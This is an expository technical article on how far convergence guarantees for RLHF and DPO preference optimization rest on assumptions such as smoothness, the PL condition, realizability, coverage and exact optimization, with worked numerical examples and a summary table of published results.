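# How far convergence guarantees for preference optimization rest on unrealistic assumptions

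## What is preference optimization, and what does a convergence guarantee promise?

Preference optimization trains a language model on comparisons between responses. Someone reads a prompt and two responses and marks the better one. A training algorithm then uses many thousands of these judgments to shift the model towards the kind of response that readers preferred. One reason to use comparisons is that they are often easier to collect than expert demonstrations, as Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) note in *Direct Preference Optimization*. The two best-known methods are reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which uses a separate reward model, and direct preference optimization (DPO), which does not.

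Many papers prove that preference optimization converges. How useful such a proof is for a network with billions of parameters depends on which quantity converges (the gradient, the loss or the model's behaviour) and on the conditions the proof needs. Papers often use the word "convergence" for results that differ in both respects.

### From comparisons to a policy

The theory treats a language model as a policy, a probability distribution $\pi(y\mid x)$ over responses $y$ to a prompt $x$. A whole response counts as a single action, however many tokens it contains. Each data point is a triple $(x, y_w, y_l)$ of a prompt, the preferred response and the rejected one.

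To get from comparisons to something a computer can maximise, most of the theory assumes the Bradley–Terry model. Some reward function $r^*$ gives each response a number, and the chance that one response beats another depends only on the difference:

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\big(r^*(x,y_1) - r^*(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

If two responses have equal rewards, each wins half the time. A response whose reward is higher by 1 wins 73% of the time, and one whose reward is higher by 3 wins 95%. The model rules out cyclic preferences (A over B, B over C, C over A), because if A has a higher reward than B and B has a higher reward than C, then A must have a higher reward than C. Only differences in reward matter, so adding an amount to $r^*$ that depends only on the prompt doesn't change any comparison. Even unlimited data can therefore determine the reward only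 up to such a shift.

RLHF starts from a reference policy $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, usually a model that has already learned from example answers, and then has two stages. The first fits a reward model $r_\phi$ to the comparisons by maximum likelihood, that is, by minimising

$$\mathcal{L}(\phi) = -\,\mathbb{E}\big[\log \sigma\big(r_\phi(x,y_w) - r_\phi(x,y_l)\big)\big].$$

The second looks for the policy that earns a high modelled reward without moving far from the reference policy:

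$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{x,\,y\sim\pi}\big[r_\phi(x,y)\big] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}).$$

The KL divergence is the average, over the policy's own responses, of $\log(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})$. Rafailov and colleagues give two reasons for the penalty: the reward model is accurate only near the responses it was trained on, and without a penalty the policy may collapse onto a few high-scoring answers. The number $\beta$ sets the penalty's strength. In practice, developers optimise this objective with a reinforcement learning algorithm, commonly proximal policy optimization (PPO).

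On paper the second stage has an exact solution. Fix a prompt, take any reward $r$, and define

$$\pi_r(y\mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,y)/\beta}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}{Z(x)}, \qquad Z(x) = \sum_{y'} e^{r(x,y')/\beta}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y'\mid x).$$

The objective for that prompt equals $\beta\log Z(x) - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_r)$. The first term does not involve $\pi$, and the divergence is zero only when the two distributions coincide, so $\pi_r$ is the only maximiser. It is the reference distribution with each response's probability multiplied by $e^{r/\beta}$ and then rescaled so that the probabilities sum to 1. If two responses start out equally likely and their rewards differ by 1, the final odds are 2.7 to 1 at $\beta = 1$ and about 22,000 to 1 at $\beta = 0.1$. Nobody can compute $Z(x)$ for a real language model, because it is a sum over every possible response.

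DPO gets round the catch by running the formula backwards. Taking logarithms gives

$$r(x,y) = \beta\log\frac{\pi_r(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)} + \beta\log Z(x).$$

The awkward term depends only on the prompt, so it cancels as soon as the Bradley–Terry model subtracts one reward from another. What remains expresses the preference probability through the policy alone. Put a trainable policy $\pi_\theta$ in the place of $\pi_r$, leave out the term that cancels, and call the rest

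$$\hat r_\theta(x,y) = \beta\,\big[\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x) - \log\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\big].$$

Maximum likelihood then gives the DPO loss, in which $z$ is the lead of the preferred response over the rejected one:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}\big[\log\big(1+e^{-z}\big)\big], \qquad z = \hat r_\theta(x,y_w) - \hat r_\theta(x,y_l).$$

Training needs no reward model and no sampling from the policy. The quantity $\hat r_\theta$ acts as a reward, and the literature calls it the implicit reward. At the start $\pi_\theta$ equals $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, so every implicit reward is zero and the loss is $\log 2 \approx 0.693$ per pair. Each gradient step then pushes the log probability of the preferred response up and that of the rejected one down, with most weight on the pairs that the implicit reward puts in the wrong order. Rafailov and colleagues also prove that the change of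 variables loses no generality, in that every reward function is the implicit reward of some policy, up to a shift that depends only on the prompt. The proof allows that policy to be any probability distribution, though, and a given network can represent only some of those.

Two-stage RLHF fits a reward model to existing comparisons, then trains the policy without updating the reward model. But the responses most worth comparing are those the final policy will produce, and that policy depends on the reward. Bilevel methods account for this dependence by choosing $\phi$ to minimise an upper objective $F(\phi, \pi_\phi)$, subject to the constraint that $\pi_\phi$ solves the KL-regularised problem for the reward $r_\phi$. The full gradient of $F$, called the hypergradient, must therefore include how $\pi_\phi$ changes with $\phi$, and proofs about bilevel methods need extra conditions to control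 it. *Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning* (Kim, Yun and colleagues, 2026) analyses a closely related method, on-policy DPO, which draws fresh pairs from the current policy in each round but then treats them as a fixed dataset.

### The conditions that proofs use

Write $f(\theta)$ for a training loss and $f^*$ for the lowest value it can approach. Almost every convergence proof begins with smoothness,

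$$\|\nabla f(\theta) - \nabla f(\theta')\| \le L\,\|\theta - \theta'\|,$$

which means that the slope cannot change abruptly. Proofs mostly use one consequence of it: at any point of the graph, a bowl of curvature $L$ can rest on that point and lie above the loss everywhere else. In symbols,

$$f(\theta') \le f(\theta) + \nabla f(\theta)^\top(\theta'-\theta) + \tfrac{L}{2}\|\theta'-\theta\|^2.$$

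Convexity bounds $f$ from below by its tangent planes, $f(\theta') \ge f(\theta) + \nabla f(\theta)^\top(\theta'-\theta)$, so every local minimum is a global minimum. Strong convexity adds $\tfrac{\mu}{2}\|\theta'-\theta\|^2$, with $\mu > 0$, to the right-hand side. The lower bound at each point is then a bowl of curvature $\mu$ instead of a plane, and $f$ has exactly one minimizer.

Large models have many parameter settings that give the same loss, which already sits badly with a single lowest point. The Polyak–Łojasiewicz (PL) condition asks for less:

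$$\tfrac12\|\nabla f(\theta)\|^2 \ge \mu\,\big(f(\theta) - f^*\big).$$

A function that satisfies the PL condition can be non-convex, but its gradient is zero only at global minimisers. Strong convexity implies the PL condition with the same $\mu$, but the PL condition does not imply strong convexity. *Linear Convergence of Gradient and Proximal-Gradient Methods Under the Polyak-Łojasiewicz Condition* (Karimi, Nutini and Schmidt, 2016) gives the example $x^2 + 3\sin^2 x$, which is not convex but satisfies PL with $\mu = 1/32$. Least squares with more parameters than data points also satisfies PL, but it is not strongly convex because it has infinitely many minimisers.

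For one pair, the reward-model loss and the DPO loss are both logistic, $\log(1+e^{-z})$, where $z$ is the margin by which the preferred response leads. For large $z$ the loss is about $e^{-z}$ and its squared slope is about $e^{-2z}$. The squared slope therefore shrinks faster than the loss, and no fixed $\mu$ satisfies the PL condition for all $z$. If the margins stay below some bound $M$, a $\mu$ of roughly $e^{-M}/2$ works, which is about 0.00002 at $M = 10$. Garrigos and Gower (2023) note in *Handbook of Convergence Theorems for (Stochastic) Gradient Methods* that logistic functions typically satisfy PL on every bounded set but not on the whole space. Theorems about preference learning therefore tend to restrict the parameters to a ball or assume a bounded reward, $|r^*| \le R$, which excludes any response that wins every time.

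The remaining conditions concern the model and the data rather than the shape of the loss. Realizability means that the target lies inside the class of functions being searched: $r^* \in \mathcal{R}$ for a class of rewards, or $\pi^* \in \Pi$ for a class of policies. *Beyond RLHF* (2025), a theoretical paper on alignment, lists realizability among the field's standard assumptions. It can be a strong assumption about human preferences. Kim and colleagues work with loglinear policies, proportional to $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{\theta^\top\varphi(x,y)}$ for a fixed list of features $\varphi$. Such a policy can be optimal only if the true reward is a weighted sum of those same features, plus a term that depends only on the prompt.

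Coverage compares the responses in the data with those a policy would produce. When the data come from the reference policy, the global version defined by Song, Swamy and colleagues (2024), in *The Importance of Online Data*, requires that for every policy $\pi$

$$\max_{x,y}\; \frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)} \le C.$$

For every policy being evaluated, no response may be more than $C$ times as likely under the policy as under the data source. This includes policies that always give one fixed response, so the data source must give each possible response a probability of at least $1/C$. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens and responses 100 tokens long, there are about $10^{470}$ possible responses, so $C$ must be at least that large.

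There are therefore weaker versions of this assumption. Song and colleagues also define a local one, which imposes the bound only on policies within a given KL distance of the reference. The constant can still be large, because KL is an average. A policy within a KL distance of 0.05 can give some response a probability of 1%, 148 times what the reference gives it. A third version, in *Statistical and Algorithmic Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2025), bounds the ratio for the optimal policy alone, and $C$ approaches 1 when the data resemble that policy's own output. Kim and colleagues compare features instead of responses. They require the data to vary in every feature direction in which the target policy varies, which can give a much smaller constant than the probability ratio.

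### Two short proofs

Take gradient descent with step size $1/L$, so that $\theta_{t+1} = \theta_t - \tfrac1L\nabla f(\theta_t)$. Insert this step into the smoothness bound and the gradient terms combine:

$$f(\theta_{t+1}) \le f(\theta_t) - \frac{1}{2L}\|\nabla f(\theta_t)\|^2.$$

Each step lowers the loss by an amount at least proportional to the squared gradient. Now add up $T$ such steps. The intermediate losses cancel, the total fall cannot exceed $f(\theta_0) - f^*$, and so

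$$\frac1T\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\|\nabla f(\theta_t)\|^2 \le \frac{2L\,\big(f(\theta_0)-f^*\big)}{T}.$$

The loss can only decrease by a finite amount, so the gradients cannot stay large forever. The lecture notes *Introduction to stochastic gradient methods* (2026) give this argument for any constant step below $2/L$. The average squared gradient is of order $1/T$, so making the bound on the gradient's length ten times smaller takes a hundred times as many steps. The inequality gives no information about the final value of the loss.

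With the PL condition the same first inequality yields far more. Replace the squared gradient by its lower bound $2\mu(f(\theta_t)-f^*)$ and subtract $f^*$ from both sides:

$$f(\theta_{t+1}) - f^* \le \Big(1-\frac{\mu}{L}\Big)\big(f(\theta_t)-f^*\big), \quad\text{hence}\quad f(\theta_T)-f^* \le \Big(1-\frac{\mu}{L}\Big)^T\big(f(\theta_0)-f^*\big).$$

Polyak proved this in 1963, and Karimi and colleagues give the short version of the proof. Optimization papers call such a geometric rate "linear" or "exponential" convergence, but it can be slower than either name suggests. For the wavy curve above, $L$ is 8 and $\mu/L$ is 1/256, so the theorem guarantees only that the gap halves about every 177 steps. For a logistic loss with margins up to 10, the guarantee is a halving every few thousand steps.

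Real training estimates the gradient from a small batch of examples, and the noise weakens the result. Karimi and colleagues show that with a constant step size, the loss falls geometrically only to a floor whose height is proportional to the step size. Shrinking the steps on the right schedule removes the floor but slows the rate to $1/T$. Both results also require a bound on the average squared size of the noisy gradients.

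### Four promises

A theorem that "preference optimization converges" may promise any of the following.

1. The gradient vanishes: $\|\nabla f(\theta_T)\| \to 0$.
2. The training loss reaches its minimum: $f(\theta_T) \to f^*$.
3. The policy is the intended one: $\pi_\theta$ approaches $\pi^*$, the closed-form solution with the true reward $r^*$ in it.
4. The policy is good by the true reward: its average $r^*$ comes close to the best that any policy achieves.

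Smoothness ensures that the gradient approaches zero. Ensuring that the loss approaches its minimum also takes convexity, PL or a similar condition, since gradient descent can stop at local minima and saddle points. With small steps and a random starting point, gradient descent will, with probability one, avoid saddle points that have a downward-curving direction, but as *Introduction to stochastic gradient methods* makes clear, this result puts no limit on the time needed. Preference training also starts from the reference model rather than a random point, and gradient descent can still stop at a local minimum.

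Even a policy that minimizes the training loss can be the wrong one. Suppose a prompt has three possible responses, A, B and C, and labellers only ever compared A with B. The DPO loss then depends only on the ratio of $\pi(A)$ to $\pi(B)$. A policy that puts 98% of its probability on C, and divides the rest between A and B in the right ratio, has exactly the same loss as the intended policy. Here the optimizer has found the minimum, but the data don't meet the coverage condition. Chance can also lead to the wrong policy. If A and B are equally good and ten labellers compare them, one of the two will win seven times or more in about a third of such trials, and the exact minimizer of the loss will reproduce that chance imbalance.

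Even the intended policy may be poor, because the objective it maximises includes the penalty. Suppose the reference policy gives the only good response a probability of 1%, and the reward is 1 for that response and 0 for all others. The intended policy raises that probability to 2.7% at $\beta = 1$ and to more than 99% at $\beta = 0.1$. For this reason, *Reward Model Learning vs. Direct Policy Optimization* (Nika, Mandal and colleagues, 2024) separates the gap that includes the penalty from the gap that counts only the true reward. The intended policy's shortfall in true reward is at most $\beta$ times the KL distance from the reference policy to the best unpenalised policy. A smaller $\beta$ reduces this shortfall, but in the paper's analysis of DPO it also magnifies the error from limited data.

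High true reward is also the hardest of the four to check, since nobody has $r^*$ outside toy problems. Rafailov and colleagues could measure it directly in one experiment, on film reviews, because they used a sentiment classifier as the true reward. For summaries, they used GPT-4 as a judge and compared it with human judges in a separate study. On the pairs that tested DPO against PPO, GPT-4 was about as good a judge as a person. It agreed with the humans 67% to 70% of the time, depending on its instructions, and the humans agreed with each other only 65% of the time.

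The promises also don't strictly build on one another. A run that stops early, while its gradient is still large, can produce a better policy than one that reaches the minimum of a misleading loss.

### Steps, comparisons and oracles

An optimization result fixes the dataset and describes how the error falls with the number of training steps. A statistical result assumes the minimiser has been found and describes how its error falls with the number of comparisons. The bounds of Nika and colleagues add a term that shrinks with the number of comparisons to a term that shrinks with the number of steps. Even endless training on the same data removes only the second term.

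The word "iteration" means different things in different papers. Kim and colleagues prove that on-policy DPO converges exponentially in the number of iterations, where each iteration collects a fresh batch of comparisons and minimises the DPO loss on it exactly. *The Crucial Role of Samplers in Online Direct Preference Optimization* (Shi, Zhou and Du, 2025) defines an iteration as a single gradient step. This is closer to what a computer does, but the paper assumes a tabular policy, which has a separate adjustable number for every response. Its main rates also assume the exact gradient, which sums over all pairs of possible responses. A second set of results allows noise in the gradient.

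Theorists use the word "oracle" for an imaginary subroutine that minimises a loss exactly, which no training run does. Song and colleagues define the RLHF and DPO policies as exact maximisers of their objectives. Nika and colleagues first assume an oracle for every optimization problem and later replace the oracles with gradient methods. Shi and colleagues call access to a maximum-likelihood oracle an impractical assumption.

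Assuming exact optimization is more defensible when the aim is to isolate the effect of data, and it weakens negative results less than positive ones. Song and colleagues prove that without global coverage, an exact DPO solution can be arbitrarily poor. Optimizing the same loss better does not prevent this, although a particular optimizer might happen to favour the harmless solutions. A positive result, such as a theorem that the exact minimiser is close to the intended policy, applies to a trained network only if training gets near the minimum, and proving that it does requires convexity, the PL condition or some substitute.

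## What do proofs for two-stage RLHF assume?

The first stage of RLHF, fitting a reward model, is a convex problem if the reward is linear in its parameters, so textbook theorems apply. The second stage, optimizing a policy, is not convex even with a single prompt and a short list of responses, and proofs for this stage use reinforcement learning theory instead.

### Fitting a linear reward

*Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons* (Zhu, Jordan and Jiao, 2023) analyses the case where the reward is a weighted sum $r_\theta(x,y)=\theta^\top\varphi(x,y)$ of $d$ fixed features. In a language model, the features would be the activations just before the output, so training would change only the last layer.

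For the $i$-th comparison, write $v_i$ for the features of the preferred response minus those of the rejected one. The margin $\theta^\top v_i$ is linear in $\theta$, and the logistic loss is convex in the margin, so the whole loss is convex. Its curvature is

$$\nabla^2\mathcal{L}(\theta)=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n \sigma'(\theta^\top v_i)\,v_iv_i^\top, \qquad \sigma'(z)=\frac{1}{2+e^{z}+e^{-z}}.$$

If no permitted $\theta$ gives a margin larger than $B$, then $\sigma'$ never falls below $\gamma = 1/(2+e^B+e^{-B})$, and the loss curves at least as much as $\gamma\Sigma$, where $\Sigma=\frac1n\sum_i v_iv_i^\top$ is the covariance of the feature differences. The error bound follows from this. Random disagreement among labellers tilts the loss at the true $\theta^*$ by an amount of order $\sqrt{d/n}$, and the curvature limits how far that tilt can move the minimum. So when $\Sigma$ is invertible,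 with probability at least $1-\delta$,

$$\|\hat\theta-\theta^*\|_\Sigma \le \frac{C}{\gamma}\sqrt{\frac{d+\log(1/\delta)}{n}},$$

for some constant $C$. The left side is the root-mean-square error in the margin over the pairs in the dataset. For other pairs the error can be larger, by a factor of up to $1/\sqrt{\lambda_{\min}}$ for a feature difference of length 1, where $\lambda_{\min}$ is the smallest eigenvalue of $\Sigma$. A feature that hardly varies within the compared pairs makes $\lambda_{\min}$ tiny.

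The factor $1/\gamma$ is roughly $e^B$. It is about 5 at $B=1$ and about 22,000 at $B=10$. If each reward can lie between −10 and 10, margins reach 20 and the factor is 485 million. If we take $C=1$ and ignore $\delta$, the bound requires about 11 million comparisons at $B=1$ and about 200 trillion at $B=10$ to reduce the error to 0.1 with 4,096 features.

Part of the factor $1/\gamma$ reflects a real difficulty. When one response is better by 10, the worse one wins once in 22,000 comparisons, and until it has won a few times, a lead of 10 can't be distinguished from a lead of 12. But the factor enters the bound's sample size twice, as $1/\gamma^2$, and enters only once in the large-sample formula that Zhu and colleagues also give. The bound also treats every pair as if it had the largest allowed margin, although a dataset of mostly close calls has far more curvature than $\gamma\Sigma$.

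The assumption that the features stay fixed is harder to excuse. Zhu and colleagues fix them to keep the analysis simple, but note that OpenAI's InstructGPT, the 2022 model whose training procedure they take as their example, kept training its features during reward learning. When the features are trained, the margin is no longer linear in the parameters. Even a toy network whose margin is the product $wu$ of two weights has a zero gradient at $w=u=0$, where the loss is $\log 2$, although other weights give a lower loss.

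A reward model that is accurate on the data doesn't guarantee a good policy either. Zhu and colleagues construct a problem with four responses in which the greedy policy, which picks the response with the highest fitted reward, falls at least 0.1 short of the best policy on average, however large the dataset. Rare responses cause the failure. If a response appears in one comparison and happens to win, maximum likelihood pushes its reward up as far as the bound allows, and the greedy policy then picks it.

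Zhu and colleagues address this with a pessimistic algorithm, which keeps every $\theta$ consistent with the data and chooses the policy whose worst-case reward over that set is highest. On the four-response problem, its shortfall shrinks as $1/\sqrt n$. In general, it also needs the data to cover the features of the best policy. They say it may not be possible to implement the algorithm directly for a neural network, and they suggest, as a rough substitute, the usual penalty for moving away from the reference policy.

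### Climbing a known reward

The cleanest results for the policy stage alone, with the reward taken as given, are in *On the Global Convergence Rates of Softmax Policy Gradient Methods* by Mei, Xiao and colleagues (2020). The analysis starts with one prompt, $K$ possible responses, rewards between 0 and 1 and a tabular softmax policy, which makes each response's probability proportional to the exponential of its score. Training follows the exact gradient of the average reward $J$, at first with no penalty.

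This objective isn't concave, and the PL condition fails. What holds is a weaker inequality,

$$\|\nabla J(\theta)\| \ge \pi_\theta(y^*)\,\big(J^*-J(\theta)\big),$$

where $y^*$ is the best response. There are two differences from PL. The constant is the current probability of the best response, which can be minute. And the gradient needs only to be proportional to the gap, where PL would make it proportional to the square root of the gap, which is much larger when the gap is small.

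Write $g_t$ for the gap after $t$ steps and $c$ for the lowest probability that $y^*$ has during training. The objective is smooth with constant 5/2, so a step of size 2/5 gives $g_{t+1}\le g_t-\tfrac15c^2g_t^2$. Dividing through by $g_tg_{t+1}$ shows that $1/g_t$ grows by at least $c^2/5$ per step, and so

$$J^*-J(\theta_t)\le\frac{5}{c^2\,t}.$$

Mei and colleagues also prove a lower bound of order $1/t$, so the dependence on $t$ can't be improved. If the policy starts out uniform over $K$ responses, $c$ is $1/K$ and the upper bound is $5K^2/t$. The largest possible gap is 1, so the upper bound is uninformative until $t$ exceeds $5K^2$. That takes only 500 steps with ten responses, but $5\times10^{940}$ steps with the $10^{470}$ possible responses of 100 tokens.

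The starting point matters in practice too, at least in small examples. With three responses whose rewards were 1.0, 0.9 and 0.1, a policy that started with probabilities of 5%, 1% and 94% was close to the optimum after 100 steps. When the first two probabilities were swapped, training took more than 7,000 steps to move away from the second-best response. While the policy mostly gives the worst response, both better responses become more likely, and the more probable of them gains faster. By the time the average reward nears 0.9, the best response's reward is only about 0.1 above the average, and this small gap is multiplied by the response's very low probability, so it gains slowly.

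With two responses one can solve the whole thing by hand. Let $p$ be the probability of the better response and $D$ its lead in reward. The gradient raises its score at the rate $Dp(1-p)$ and lowers the other score at the same rate, so the log odds $\log\frac{p}{1-p}$ grow at the rate $2Dp(1-p)$. Converting to probabilities gives

$$\frac{dp}{dt}=2D\,p^2(1-p)^2.$$

While $p$ is small, this is nearly $2Dp^2$, so $p$ takes a time of about $1/(2Dp_0)$ to grow from a small starting probability $p_0$ to a sizeable one. With $D=1$ and $p_0=0.001$, that is 500 units of time, or 1,250 steps of size 2/5. With $p_0=10^{-6}$, it is a thousand times longer. If the model gives a probability of one half to every token of a particular 100-token response, that response has $p_0\approx10^{-30}$.

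Real training can be faster than this calculation suggests because a network, unlike a tabular policy, shares parameters among responses, so rewarding one good answer also makes similar ones more likely. But real training also samples responses instead of summing over all of them, which can make it slower. At $p_0=10^{-6}$, it would need about a million samples to see the better response even once.

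### What the KL penalty changes

Let $u$ be the increase in the log odds since training started at the reference policy. With the penalty, the two-response equation becomes

$$\frac{du}{dt}=2p(1-p)\,(D-\beta u).$$

At the start $u=0$ and the penalty has no effect, so escaping from a small $p_0$ takes as long as before. The penalty changes the limit to the closed-form solution $u=D/\beta$ and makes the final phase of convergence geometric.

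The geometric rate at the destination is $2\beta p(1-p)$, which can be slow. With $D=1$, $\beta=0.1$ and $p_0=1\%$, the remaining distance in log odds halves only every 780 units of time near the end, although moving away from the low starting probability took about 50. This slowness hardly matters for quality, because by then the policy almost always gives the better response. With $p_0=10^{-6}$ instead, the policy gives the better response only 2.2% of the time even at the destination.

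Mei and colleagues prove the general version for an entropy penalty, which is equivalent to a KL penalty with a uniform reference policy. Their regularised objective satisfies a PL-type inequality whose constant depends on the smallest probability the policy gives to any response. With $10^{470}$ responses, that probability can't exceed $10^{-470}$. The inequality gives a geometric rate of convergence, but to the optimum of the penalised objective. To remove this bias, they suggest switching the penalty off after a first phase, whose length grows as $e^{1/\tau}$ in the penalty strength $\tau$. At $\tau=0.1$, this factor is again about 22,000.

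Changing the update rule helps more than adding a penalty. Natural policy gradient rescales the gradient to undo the softmax's distortion. In the two-response case, this removes the factor $p(1-p)$, so the log odds grow at a constant rate. Raising $p$ from one in a million to one half then takes 14 units of time at $D=1$, compared with 500,000 under ordinary policy gradient.

How badly the plain gradient can do over many steps of decision is the subject of *Softmax Policy Gradient Methods Can Take Exponential Time to Converge*. Li, Wei and colleagues (2021) build a chain of states, with at most three actions in each, where good choices early on become visible only after later states have learned theirs. The policy starts uniform and the gradient is exact. Even so, the time a state needs is at least of the order of the time needed two states earlier, raised to the power 1.5. If the first state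 took 1,000 steps and the constants were 1, the twenty-first would take $10^{173}$. The formal lower bound on the number of steps is

$$\frac{c_1}{\eta}\,|\mathcal S|^{\,2^{c_2/(1-\gamma_d)}},$$

with $|\mathcal S|$ the number of states, $\eta$ the step size, $\gamma_d$ the discount factor and $c_1,c_2$ constants. That many steps are necessary just to bring the average shortfall down to 0.07.

This theorem doesn't apply to the one-step view, which treats a whole response as a single action, and the bound of $5K^2/t$ still holds there. The theorem could matter for token-by-token training, but it only shows that hard problems exist, and nobody has shown that writing text resembles that chain. Li, Wei and colleagues contrast this result with natural policy gradient, whose known bound doesn't grow with the number of states. They see this as a reason for the success of PPO, which builds on natural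 policy gradient. In practice, PPO uses sampled responses and approximate updates, so the natural policy gradient bound helps motivate it but doesn't directly carry over.

### A bound for the whole pipeline

Nika and colleagues put the two stages together for a linear reward and a loglinear policy. Up to constants and logarithms, the policy's shortfall in true reward after $t$ steps of each stage is at most

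$$\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi^{\text{opt}}\|\pi_{\text{ref}})+\sqrt{\frac{d_R}{n}}+\Big(1-\frac1n\Big)^t+\frac{e^{-t}}{\beta},$$

where $\pi^{\text{opt}}$ maximises the true reward without a penalty and $d_R$ is the number of reward features. (Their bound for DPO depends on the number of policy features instead.)

The first term is the suboptimality that the penalty introduces. With an optimization oracle, RLHF could remove this term by setting $\beta$ to zero, but for any fixed number of steps the last term grows without limit as $\beta$ shrinks.

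The second term is the estimation error from Zhu and colleagues. It hides a coverage constant and a factor exponential in the permitted size of the reward parameters. Nika and colleagues also assume that true rewards lie between 0 and 1, so no response can beat another more than 73% of the time. This is implausible when one response gets a sum right and the other gets it wrong.

The third term comes from reward training, where the published proof has a gap. It derives the PL condition from a positive lower bound on the size of the gradient throughout the permitted ball of parameters. This bound fails when the minimum lies inside the ball, because the gradient is zero there. Training still converges geometrically when $\Sigma$ is invertible, since the loss is then strongly convex on the ball with constant $\gamma\lambda_{\min}$, but the number of steps depends on $\gamma$ and the covariance.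 With 4,096-dimensional feature vectors of length at most 1 and margins up to 10, the guarantee is at best that the excess loss halves every 16 million steps.

The last term requires the policy stage to use an update that resembles natural policy gradient, and the matrix of policy features to have full column rank. That matrix has one column for each pair of training prompt and possible response, so the model needs at least as many features as there are pairs. Free text would require more than $10^{470}$ features, and a loglinear policy with that many is effectively a tabular policy. Nika and colleagues call the condition unrestrictive because one can always choose a different feature representation, but this is true only when the possible responses form a short list.

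All four terms rest on the assumption that the true reward is linear in the given features. In a separate theorem with exact optimization, Nika and colleagues let the best linear reward be wrong by up to $\epsilon$ on any response. This adds a term of $2\epsilon$ to the bound, which more comparisons do not reduce.

### Collecting comparisons during training

Online RLHF gathers new comparisons as the policy changes. In each round of the theoretical version, an algorithm fits a reward to all the data so far, computes the best policy for that reward, draws a prompt and two responses, and gets a label for which response is preferred. Most of the proofs use an optimistic algorithm, which chooses, among rewards that fit the data about equally well, one under which some policy could do very well. This leads it to try responses on which it has little data.

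Chen, Chen and colleagues (2025) review these algorithms in *Avoiding exp(R_max) scaling in RLHF through Preference-based Exploration*. By their account, the method of Xiong and colleagues (2024) has a guarantee on the number of comparisons it needs but must solve an intractable problem to choose what to explore, so the experiments used heuristic variants. Xie and colleagues (2024) made the exploration practical by adding a bonus to the DPO loss. Their theorem still assumes that this loss is optimized exactly in every round, and the number of comparisons it requires grows exponentially with $R_{\max}$, the range of the true reward.

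It is reasonable to assume an exact optimum when the reward is linear, since a convex solver can get arbitrarily close to it, but no such solver exists for neural networks. The theorems also require exact optimization very often. The algorithm that Chen and colleagues propose runs a new optimization after each comparison, so a theorem that requires a million comparisons also requires a million exact solutions. In their experiments, they ran three rounds of ordinary training.

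The exponential in $R_{\max}$ is the same $e^B$ factor that appears in reward learning, and Chen and colleagues trace part of it to the choice of opponent, the policy whose responses are compared with the current policy's. Several algorithms use the reference policy as the opponent. Once the current policy is much better, it wins nearly every time, and the labels carry almost no information about how to improve further. Their algorithm, SE-POPO, replaces the opponent at intervals with a policy it has already improved. In each interval, the policy gains at least a constant amount of reward over the opponent, so about $R_{\max}$ intervals are enough. SE-POPO then needs on the order of $d\,R_{\max}^7/\varepsilon^2$ comparisons, up to logarithmic factors, to reach a shortfall of $\varepsilon$. The main theorem, which gives this bound, assumes that the preference probability itself is linear in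 fixed features.

If the constants were equal and the older bounds grew as $e^{R_{\max}}$, the new bound, which grows as $R_{\max}^7$, would be smaller only above $R_{\max}\approx21.5$, where the worse response wins about once in two billion comparisons. In experiments with an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model, the final win rates on held-out prompts differed little, at 73.3% for SE-POPO, 73.0% for the method of Xie and colleagues, and 72.4% for repeated DPO with no exploration bonus. The experiments better support the point about opponents. Between the second and third rounds, the win rate rose from 86.8% to 89.4% when the opponent was always the starting model, and from 87.0% to 91.2% when both responses came from the current policy.

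Optimism may not be necessary. *Greedy Sampling Is Provably Efficient for RLHF* (2025) analyses an algorithm that samples from the policy implied by its latest reward estimate. Its total shortfall over $T$ rounds, measured on the penalised objective, grows only as $\log T$, as it does for optimistic algorithms. The KL penalty makes this possible because, with bounded rewards, every candidate policy gives each response at least a fixed fraction of its probability under the reference policy. However, the bound contains a factor of $e^{1/\beta}$, which is again about 22,000 at $\beta=0.1$.

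### Dropping the demand for full coverage

*Towards a Theoretical Understanding to the Generalization of RLHF* by Li, Yi and colleagues (2026) goes after a different assumption. The authors take the true reward as known and linear, which leaves out reward learning altogether, and ask how well a loglinear policy trained on $n$ prompts does on new ones. Rescale the reward so that $\beta=1$. The gradient of the training objective is then

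$$\nabla J(\theta)=V(\theta)\,(\theta^*-\theta),$$

where $V(\theta)$ is the covariance of the features under the current policy, averaged over the training prompts. If $V$ is invertible, the gradient vanishes only at $\theta^*$. This is the strict coverage condition, and Li, Yi and colleagues write that practice often fails to meet it, because real features tend to lie near a low-dimensional surface.

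Their main theorems use a weaker condition, that the part of any response's features outside the directions seen in training shrinks at least as fast as $1/n$. Training then can't recover $\theta^*$ exactly, but every stationary point has the same value of the training objective, so a vanishing gradient implies that the training objective is optimal. This is rare for a non-concave problem and depends on the linear reward and the matching policy class. After $T$ steps of gradient ascent, the shortfall in the penalised objective is of order $T^{-1/4}+n^{-1/2}$, or $T^{-1/8}+n^{-1/2}$ with stochastic gradients. With 10,000 prompts, the optimization error matches the statistical error after $10^8$ full-gradient steps or $10^{16}$ stochastic ones.

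The constants include the inverse of the smallest positive eigenvalue of $V$. In the two-response example, $V$ is $p(1-p)$, which falls to 0.0045 when the policy gives one response a probability of 99.6%, so the guarantee weakens as the policy becomes more decisive. Li, Yi and colleagues also assume that the responses to each prompt have linearly independent features, which again limits the number of responses to the number of features. They checked the rates in simulations with 24 and 32 dimensions, which don't show whether a language model's features meet even the weaker condition.

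| Result | Model class | Main assumptions | What it proves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhu and colleagues | Linear reward | Fixed features, margins up to $B$, coverage of the best policy's features | Reward error of order $e^B\sqrt{d/n}$; good true reward for a pessimistic policy |
| Mei and colleagues, no penalty | Tabular softmax policy | Known reward in [0, 1], exact gradient | Shortfall of order $1/(c^2t)$, with $c$ the lowest probability of the best response |
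| Mei and colleagues, entropy penalty | Tabular softmax policy | Known reward in [0, 1], exact gradient | Geometric convergence to the penalised optimum, at a rate that depends on the rarest response |
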